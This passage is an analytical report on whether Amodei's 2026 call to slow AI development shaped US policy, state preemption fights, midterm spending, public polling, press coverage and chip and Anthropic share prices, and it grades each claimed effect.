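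The signatories agreed to something close to the opposite of Amodei's plan on pace. He wants companies to slow down together, but the Accord, as The Tribune reproduces it, begins by making each company responsible for the safety of its own technology and for earning people's trust. That is much closer to what Zuckerberg and Huang said at the time. Zuckerberg had argued two weeks earlier that trust would distinguish companies' models, and Huang told reporters at the White House that "Safety is how trust is earned."

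Amodei's three steps include nothing like the internal controls, the internal team or the board committee. These arrangements look like ordinary corporate risk management, in which the people who run a process control it, a separate team checks them, auditors check both and the board oversees everyone. The National Law Review notes that banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies routinely rely on testing of this kind. Someone could have drafted the whole page from a bank's compliance manual without reading Amodei's essay, although Amodei also took his idea for evaluators from banking.

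### Did the essay cause the Accord?

The Accord came 17 days after the essay, so the essay could have influenced it, but the wording gives little evidence that it did. The Accord uses "evaluator", Amodei's preferred word, as an alternative to "auditor", and contains none of his more distinctive phrases.

Officials gave Amodei no credit. David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership, and Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Basu notes that Amodei had become a bogeyman for Trump's supporters, so the White House would probably have kept quiet about any influence he had. Its silence is therefore weak evidence about whether he had any.

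Journalists disagree about what led to the Accord. Basu presents it as Washington's response to a run of safety failures. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* attributes the pressure to both the cybersecurity incidents and the developers' calls for pacing. The promise about hacking seems more likely to be a response to the incidents, since Amodei's three steps don't mention hacking and the attack on Hugging Face was the best-known example of it.

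Amodei gave that attack as one of his two reasons for writing the essay. The attack could easily have led both Amodei to call for a slowdown and Trump to call a meeting. In that case, the essay and the Accord would have appeared within weeks of each other even if neither had influenced the other.

A better argument for some influence is that Amodei's essay helped cause the Accord by giving the White House something to answer. Trump cast the Accord as proof that a divided industry could still govern itself, and the industry was divided largely over the essay. Without that public quarrel over slowing down, there would have been less reason to bring the rivals together. Trump continued to oppose federal legislation after the Accord, which Duball calls a stopgap for such legislation.

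Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", and so did Zuckerberg, who had opposed a slowdown. They disagree so much that their shared description probably means the Accord hasn't settled anything between them.

### What the White House did next

On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. The force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). These consultations might lead the force to ask for stricter rules, but they do not by themselves give it power over companies.

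The Justice Department created its own task force by memo on 13 October and announced it on 5 November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's work as coordinating investigations, protecting American technology and stopping misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. The task force will also be the department's main contact with Clayton's force and advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

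Amodei mainly fears that companies will lose control of the systems they are building, while the memo, as described, is mostly about other people misusing or stealing those systems. The task force could still investigate a company whose agents broke into someone else's computers. But its stated purpose fits an administration that was already worried about foreign rivals, and can be explained without the September endorsements.

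On the day of the Accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In late November he said that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term compulsory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would need a formal process and might violate the First Amendment. The change makes the legislation confusing to follow, because the Sanders-Casar bill would ban superintelligence, by which its sponsors mean AI that surpasses people, while Trump's term covers AI in general.

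### China, the United Nations and Paris

On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a continuing dialogue on AI. The channel fits Amodei's wish for coordination with authoritarian governments, and he praised it in his November essay. It also fits Altman's call for a compact between Washington and Beijing, which Gonzalez (2026) reported in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* and which Altman made the week before the announcement.

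Governments usually settle the results of a state visit well in advance, so thirteen days was very little time to arrange the channel from scratch. American and Chinese officials had also already held talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The essay may have made the channel more welcome at home, but there is no evidence that it put the channel on the agenda.

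Amodei's plan also includes keeping advanced chips from China. On this issue, Huang's private lobbying had more visible results than Amodei's public arguments, at least until the autumn. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments.

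Policy shifted towards tighter chip restrictions in November. On the 16th, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Members of both parties also tried to attach chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, with support from Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. Amodei called for the same kinds of restriction in his second essay, but he published it two weeks after the Commerce rule.

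His earlier advocacy might have helped, but a scandal at [company] explains the timing much better. [CEO] acknowledged an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. He resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after [president] lobbied its directors. Lau and colleagues report that the affair intensified criticism of the administration's chip policy and that [CEO]'s return added momentum to the push in Congress.

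Altman and Amodei also briefed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. The briefing gave the two company heads direct access to diplomats from 15 countries, including the five permanent members, which hold vetoes. Two of those five would have to agree on any worldwide limit. The briefing didn't commit any of the 15 countries to anything.

In November, a smaller group of governments (Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. The last two promises go beyond the White House Accord.

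France was the only permanent member of the Security Council to sign, as the American and Chinese governments were among those that did not. The companies that joined included two whose leaders had called for or endorsed pacing. Google and Meta did not join, although Google's AI chief had also spoken in favour of pacing. Enforcement is as unclear as it is for the Accord.

### What changed in Congress

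Members of Congress had their own proposals before Amodei called for a slowdown. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

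On 23 July the same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The essay appeared seven weeks later, so it can't be credited with the bill. The attack on Hugging Face that month probably didn't inspire the bill either, because Hugging Face first disclosed it only a week before the bill was introduced.

Responses after 12 September were mixed. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, gave qualified support to the call to slow down. Speaker Johnson said after the Accord that an earlier House report on AI legislation had been "rendered obsolete" by the technology and that consensus was "elusive". Both reasons could be true, and until January he controlled what came to a vote.

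On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say that the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

Of the mainstream bills, Trahan's most closely matches Amodei's September argument, because it addresses recursive self-improvement, the first of his two reasons for slowing down. It predates the waiting period he proposed on 30 November, so that proposal could not have influenced it. Trahan could also have taken the idea from other sources, including the July letter from AI companies' employees and the Sanders-Casar bill. A statement from her about its origin would do much to clarify whether Amodei influenced the bill. Its requirement to disclose self-improvement and submit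 to an audit is much milder than a limit on the pace of AI development.

House members from both parties also started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, with more than two dozen members. Its members plan to respond rapidly after an AI incident, using contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened. This focus on incidents suggests that the caucus was probably more a response to the summer's events than to the essay.

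### The fight over state laws

Most of the fight over preemption also began earlier. The main steps were:

- December 2025: Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and makes states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- February 2026: the White House tells Utah's Senate leader that a Republican AI safety bill is "unfixable", and the bill dies in the state Senate.
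- March: the White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- July: the FTC seeks comment on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws.
- November: Trahan proposes that stricter state laws should survive.

The administration already held its view firmly before the September endorsements, as the Utah case shows. A bill by state representative Doug Fiefia would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It had cleared a House committee without dissent when the White House intervened, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, so opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't turn most Republican voters in his district against him.

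Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to cancel state laws. None of the administration's steps was a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026), so their legal effect depends on the courts unless Congress acts.

Companies understandably object to 50 sets of state rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, wants a "harmonized national approach" and says that inconsistent requirements hurt small businesses most. CCIA estimates that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cautions that the figure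 depends on the group's own assumptions.

At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia objected to the length of a proposed three-year bar on state rules, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state borders to the federal government and let states keep their power over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Since Amodei is mainly concerned with catastrophic risks, this division would leave Amodei's proposals almost entirely to Congress.

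Trahan's compromise, "floor preemption," would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and override weaker ones. But it can be hard to tell which law is stronger. If a state required more frequent audits than the federal law but exempted more companies from them, a court would have to decide whether the state law was stronger overall or judge each provision separately. Companies would then face some of the uncertainty that Schruers wants to remove.

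Amodei asked for a federal floor 11 days after Trahan's outline, so, judging by the dates alone, he might have been following her lead. The change in Congress is the simplest explanation for her new position. Before the midterms she needed Republican votes to get anything through the House, and afterwards she could expect a Democratic majority.

### Money and the midterms

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They also won six more governorships, for a total of 30. People with money from the AI industry had supported candidates on both sides of the argument about regulation.

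Public First, a political group whose backers include Anthropic and Amodei, favours stricter rules and spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, whose backers include Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen, wants light federal rules and spent at least $54 million. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, 10 of the 17 candidates that Public First supported won, compared with 41 of the 48 that Leading the Future supported, with two of its races still undecided.

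The second record looks much better, but Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. Suppose, with invented odds, that without the group's spending, 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning and the other eight each had a 40% chance. On average, about 41 would have won anyway. A fair measure of the group's influence would compare each result with what forecasters expected before it spent money, and would concentrate on the close races.

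The network did badly in the close races. It contributed more than $4.1 million to the campaign for Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. (Other reports put the total between $2 million and $4.8 million, apparently because they count different parts of the network.) *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI political groups lost.

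Leading the Future's clearest success came in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a congressional primary in Manhattan. The group had spent $8 million against him, while Public First had spent $15 million supporting him. These totals don't show how the race would have gone without spending by either group.

Campaign spending can also work without changing an election result. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, thinks Leading the Future wanted to frighten legislators out of "sticking their necks out on AI safety". If she is right, the group's influence would lie in bills that legislators never introduced, which election results can't measure. The threat should be weaker after November. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported before the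 vote that the groups were changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties.

The leaders' donations don't always match their endorsements. Amodei's do, since Public First supports the kind of law he asks for. While OpenAI was calling for mandatory national rules, Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). But Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation to Leading the Future's network in September. If he did so after the 12th, the argument over pacing may have affected him, or he may have noticed that the group was becoming unpopular.

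Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, about seven times as much as Public First. Roughly half supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. Musk had agreed with Amodei in three words, but he then spent heavily on the party whose president opposed a federal AI law. This suggests that pacing ranked low among his reasons for giving, though it doesn't prove he was insincere about AI, since he cares about many other issues.

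Two of the winners matter for AI legislation because they have written it before. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, will join the House in January. Public First helped both of them. Colorado replaced its law in May with one that EPIC considers much weaker, so Rutinel knows from experience that a law may be replaced after it passes.

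### Grading the claimed effects

In the table, "supported" means there is direct evidence of influence, such as an official's own words. "Possible" means the dates fit but another cause could explain the result. "Unsupported" means the dates rule out the claim or there is no evidence for it beyond the dates.

| Claimed effect of the September essay and endorsements | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
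| They gave supporters of a ban an argument | Supported | Sanders cited the leaders' own admissions |
| They led to the White House Accord | Possible | The summer's attack could explain both |
| They put outside evaluators into the Accord | Possible | The idea matches, but the wording is generic |
| They made Trump accept a slower pace | Unsupported | The Accord contains no limit on pace |
| They led to Clayton's appointment | Unsupported | Only the timing fits |
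| They produced the US-China incident channel | Unsupported | Thirteen days is very short, and earlier talks existed |
| They brought Altman and Amodei to the Security Council | Possible | The invitation may have come earlier |
| They led to the Paris call | Possible | Anthropic and OpenAI signed, but it says little about who proposed it |
| They led to the FRONTIER Act | Unsupported | Its sponsors introduced it in July |
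| They added self-improvement to the revised bill | Possible | The subject matches, but Trahan had other sources |
| They saved stricter state laws from preemption | Unsupported | The election is a better explanation |
| They led to SB 813 and AB 1405 | Unsupported | California enacted both before the essay |

The one effect graded "supported" is modest, because Sanders had already announced his bill and would have argued for it anyway. Several of the "possible" grades could change if drafts of the Accord or correspondence about Trahan's bill became public. Democrats have promised to investigate AI companies when they take over congressional committees in January, and they could obtain some of those documents by subpoena.

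## Effects on public opinion, the press and investors

Endorsements can also influence policy indirectly, by changing what voters ask of their representatives or where investors put their money. Within days of Amodei's September essay, pollsters asked Americans about slowing AI development, and share prices moved on the next trading day. But most Americans favoured slower, more careful development before the leaders spoke, so the endorsements can account for less of that support.

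### When a speaker persuades

In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert showed why a rational person might listen to a biased adviser. Advice that fits the adviser's bias changes little because the listener expected it, but advice against the bias can change the listener's mind because it is rare.

Jensen Huang's company sells AI chips, so a listener might expect him to oppose a slowdown whether or not one is needed. To use invented numbers, suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that a slowdown is needed, and expects Huang to oppose one 95% of the time when it isn't needed and 80% of the time when it is. His opposition would lower her estimate only slightly, to about 27%, but his support would raise it to 63%.

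By this reasoning, Altman's endorsement should have been more persuasive than Musk's. Musk has warned about AI for over a decade, while Altman told the Senate in 2025 that requiring government approval for new models would be disastrous. But the effect depends on what listeners think AI companies want. Those who think the companies want to sell as much as possible will see a call to slow down as advice against their own interest, while those who agree with David Sacks that the companies want rules to keep out competitors will see it as self-serving.

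Chun-Fang Chiang and Brian Knight studied the influence of newspaper endorsements in a 2011 paper. They used daily voter surveys from the 2000 and 2004 American presidential campaigns to compare a newspaper's readers just before and just after it endorsed a candidate. Readers became more likely to support the candidate their paper recommended. Left-leaning papers had less influence when they endorsed the Democrat than neutral or right-leaning papers did, and right-leaning papers likewise had less influence when they endorsed the Republican.

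Experiments have found that people sometimes adopt a politician's position when given little argument for it. David Broockman and Daniel Butler persuaded American state legislators to send constituents letters with randomly varied content. Constituents often moved towards the legislator's view even when the letter barely justified it. In 2017, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Americans that Donald Trump supported a liberal policy and told others that he supported the conservative alternative. Many Republicans adopted whichever position they were told he held. No chief executive has a comparable following among voters, so Trump's rejection of a slowdown could matter more to Republicans than all the endorsements combined.

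Critics often say that warnings about extinction distract people from harm AI is already doing, such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in three survey experiments, published in 2025, on a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' argument, but it doesn't show whether the warnings distract lawmakers, who have limited time.

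### What Americans already thought

At least three polls before September 2026 found large majorities in favour of caution. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported a YouGov survey for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) covers a Harris poll, and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes the network's own poll of registered voters. The table lists these with two polls from after the essay, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

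| Pollster | When | People asked | For caution | For speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | July 2023 | 1,001 | 72% would slow AI down | 8% would speed it up |
| Harris | Published May 2025 | Not given | 77% would get AI right even if progress is slower | 23% would advance fast despite errors |
| Fox News | December 2025 | 1,001 | About 80% want careful development | About 20% want rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China |
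| Reuters/Ipsos | Ended 20 September 2026 | 1,277 | 55% call slowing down a good thing | 13% call it a bad thing |
| AP-NORC | Published October 2026 | Not given | 64% say AI is developing too fast | 8% say too slowly |

Differences in question wording explain much of the apparent fall in support for a slowdown after the leaders endorsed it. Harris and Fox made people choose between two options, while almost a third of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll were unsure or didn't answer. Among those who did take a side, 81% favoured slowing down, close to Fox's result nine months earlier.

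The earlier questions were also easier to agree with. Few people will tell a pollster that they want companies to rush and make mistakes, and people can agree that AI should be done right without supporting a waiting period or a limit on training. The polls also found different age patterns. In the Harris poll, baby boomers were the most cautious generation, at 91%. In Fox's, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to want a slower pace. The wording may explain this difference, because Harris's question mentioned errors and Fox's mentioned China, and older people may have been responding to those details.

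### What changed in September

Reuters and Ipsos had regularly asked Americans about AI's impact on society since March. The share who said it was negative was 36% in August and 39% in September, the highest so far, according to The Straits Times.

That is a small change. If the August sample was about the same size, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 4 points between two such polls. The question is about AI's effect on society, which someone could consider harmful without wanting a slowdown. Jacob Coxon's widely read resignation came four days before the essay, so even a real increase would have at least two possible causes.

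The leaders did get people's attention. In the same poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, but even half that share would be a large audience for an argument about how companies train models.

Polls also differ on how much Americans would give up for a slowdown. When Reuters and Ipsos made people choose, 73% put safe and responsible development above staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% chose the reverse. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), reporting a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and more wanted to slow it down. Many people evidently want America to go more slowly and still win, which is much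 the same as what Amodei wants.

Concern about losing control of AI hasn't displaced concern about jobs. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people can worry about both.

### Trust in the companies

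Technology leaders called for restraint, but most of the public didn't trust them to exercise it. In the 2023 YouGov poll, 82% of respondents said they didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI, while 56% supported having a federal agency do it and 14% opposed the idea. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said they worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

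People who distrust companies don't necessarily trust government. When Fox asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Amodei's proposal for a federal agency could therefore appeal to the majority who want rules but still divide them over who should write those rules. CBS News found that people thought companies and government should share the responsibility.

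### Whether opinion has split by party

In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. A partisan gap existed before Trump dismissed the case for a slowdown in mid-September. Fox had found in December 2025 that majorities of both parties wanted a slower pace, with Democrats more likely to want one. The gap may have widened since, but the two polls used different questions, so comparing them can't show whether it did.

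CBS interviewed people a few days after Trump's first rejection and reported that views of AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship". Republicans may not yet have heard his view, or CBS may have asked about less divisive questions. Either way, many Republicans had not adopted his view by October. The Los Angeles Times also reports that 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI and that few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Either party could therefore still claim the issue, and opinion could become more partisan if one does.

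### How to isolate the leaders' effect

None of these polls can distinguish the effect of the leaders' words from the effect of the events around them, but a survey experiment could. Researchers would give everyone the same description of a proposal, such as the 60 to 90 day waiting period, and randomly vary the supporters named. One group would read that Amodei supported it, another that Altman and Musk agreed with him, and a third that university scientists supported it, while a control group would see no names. A fifth group could read about the endorsements together with Trump's rejection. Any difference in support between the groups would come from the names.

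If 55% of the control group supported the proposal, the experiment would need about 1,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point effect, and about 4,300 to detect a 3-point effect. The researchers should also ask participants what they think the speaker stands to gain, because Calvert's theory predicts opposite results for those who suspect the speaker of trying to keep out competitors and those who don't. Asking participants about the proposal again a few weeks later would show whether the effect lasts.

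The hardest problem is that most Americans have already heard about the endorsements. Someone who knows that Amodei wants to slow down learns little from being told again, so the experiment could find no effect even if the original news had a large one. Researchers could avoid this by testing a less familiar proposal or by asking people in a country where the story got little coverage. They could also use Chiang and Knight's method. A pollster who was already polling daily in September could compare answers from 9 to 11 September, after Coxon's resignation, with answers from the days after the essay. But Trump responded so quickly that he could have influenced all but the first day or so of answers after the essay.

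### The press

Most voters learned about Amodei's roughly 3,800-word essay from other people's summaries. Studies of the press in 2023 are a useful precedent. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins analysed 671 headlines about AI published by British news media from January to May of that year, a period that included the release of the pause letter, and found that impending danger was one of the main themes. They did not aim to measure the letter's effect, and ChatGPT's popularity would have produced many such headlines without it. In a LessWrong forum post that December, Erich Grunewald examined measures such as web searches and funding and found little evidence that extinction warnings had drawn attention away from present harms.

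Counting articles about pacing would show how much attention the September endorsements received, but a study should also record how accurately journalists described them. The Los Angeles Times printed an Associated Press explanation that the leaders wanted a slowdown so that government regulation could catch up, but Amodei's main reason in September was to let safety research catch up. Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026) reported that Musk and Altman agreed with Amodei, but left out Musk's view that research would hardly slow. A reader could reasonably have concluded that three companies had agreed to slow down.

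### The falls of 14 September

Amodei published his essay on a Saturday, so investors could not respond in the markets until Monday 14 September. The closing prices in the table come from The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026) and dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026). SoftBank's figure is the fall in its shares during trading, reported in The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (2026).

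| Shares | Change | A possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia chip index | −5.9% | Companies might buy fewer chips |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | The same |
| SoftBank, an investor in OpenAI | As much as −13.2% | Altman had also ruled out selling shares in 2026 |
| ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday | +4% to +7.4% | Slower AI would threaten their software less |
| CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Okta | +12% to +14% | Fear of AI attacks might increase demand for security |
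| S&P 500 | −0.5% | The market as a whole |

Shareholders had other reasons to sell that day. The interest rate on ten-year US government debt briefly passed 5% for the first time since 2023, oil was expensive, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates that week. But those pressures don't easily explain why security companies rose by more than 10% while chipmakers fell, so the weekend's news about AI probably moved prices too.

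It is hard to infer from share prices alone how much more likely investors thought a slowdown had become. If a real slowdown would reduce the value of chipmakers by 30%, a 6% fall would be consistent with investors raising its probability by 20 percentage points. If it would reduce their value by 60%, the same fall would be consistent with an increase of only 10 points. Some of the fall may also have had nothing to do with a slowdown, because a warning that AI agents could take over the internet may also lead investors to expect regulation and lawsuits.

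Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reported the analyst Gil Luria's explanation for why Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose that morning while Nvidia fell. Luria said that if progress slowed, the companies that buy chips could stop building data centres and keep the profits from those they already had. The logic is sound, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single morning, and prices changed during that morning. Reuters had Meta up by around 2% at one point, while The Straits Times reported a drop of more than 1.4% in early trading.

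Luria himself doubted that a slowdown was happening, because no company had announced a halt to training. Bloomberg's *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers* (2026) quotes Max Kettner of HSBC calling the fears "overblown". Timothy Arcuri of UBS saw a significant new risk for chipmakers but no massive slowdown, because the leading labs had only recently committed to large new investments in infrastructure. Broadcom's shares fell 4.8%, although Asianet Newsable reported that Hock Tan, who runs the chipmaker, said the debate had not changed his long-term outlook at all.

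Chip shares also fall this far for other reasons. Constantin (2026), in *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*, described a drop around the start of July that was twice as large as September's and happened as investors moved money from chips into software. In one October week the same index lost 11.4% over inflation and doubts about AI spending, according to CNA's *US chip stocks rise after steepest weekly selloff in months*. By 17 September chip shares were recovering, which Mint's *Chip stocks surge* attributed to lower interest rates on government debt and analysts' confidence in AI spending. Neither the fall nor the recovery therefore proves whether investors believed the leaders' words.

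### Anthropic's shares

Amodei's call to slow down didn't scare investors away from his own company. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares in November at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had aimed for, and raised more than $107 billion including private sales. Buyers may have liked his caution, expected it to cost the company little, or cared mainly about revenue, which had grown 1,300% in a year.

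Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on 30 November, when Amodei announced the training delay and proposed his law. A South Korean report, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), suggests that the safety measures had made investors trust the company more, but also that some were buying because the shares had become cheap. There is good evidence for the second explanation. The shares had fallen as low as $73.85 on 25 November, and MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 10.9%* records a large rise on the 27th, the last trading day before the essay. They continued to rise afterwards, reaching a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

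Investors had other news to consider. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), from a German investment site, says nobody can prove that the essay caused the rise in Anthropic's shares. It describes an unconfirmed rumour that an AI lab had broken a widely used form of encryption, and reports that Anthropic was preparing an announcement about a different form of encryption. Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day* points to the company's expected entry into the Nasdaq-100, which would require funds that track the index to buy its shares.

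The delay also wasn't entirely news, because Anthropic had disclosed it in its October prospectus. The rise is therefore weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

The Philadelphia chip index rose 2.7% on 30 November, which makes the September explanation harder to accept. If investors sold chipmakers' shares on 14 September because they expected AI companies to slow down, an actual delay and a proposal for a compulsory speed limit should have given them a reason to sell again. Investors might have doubted that Congress would pass the law, already priced in a slowdown, or been thinking about something else.
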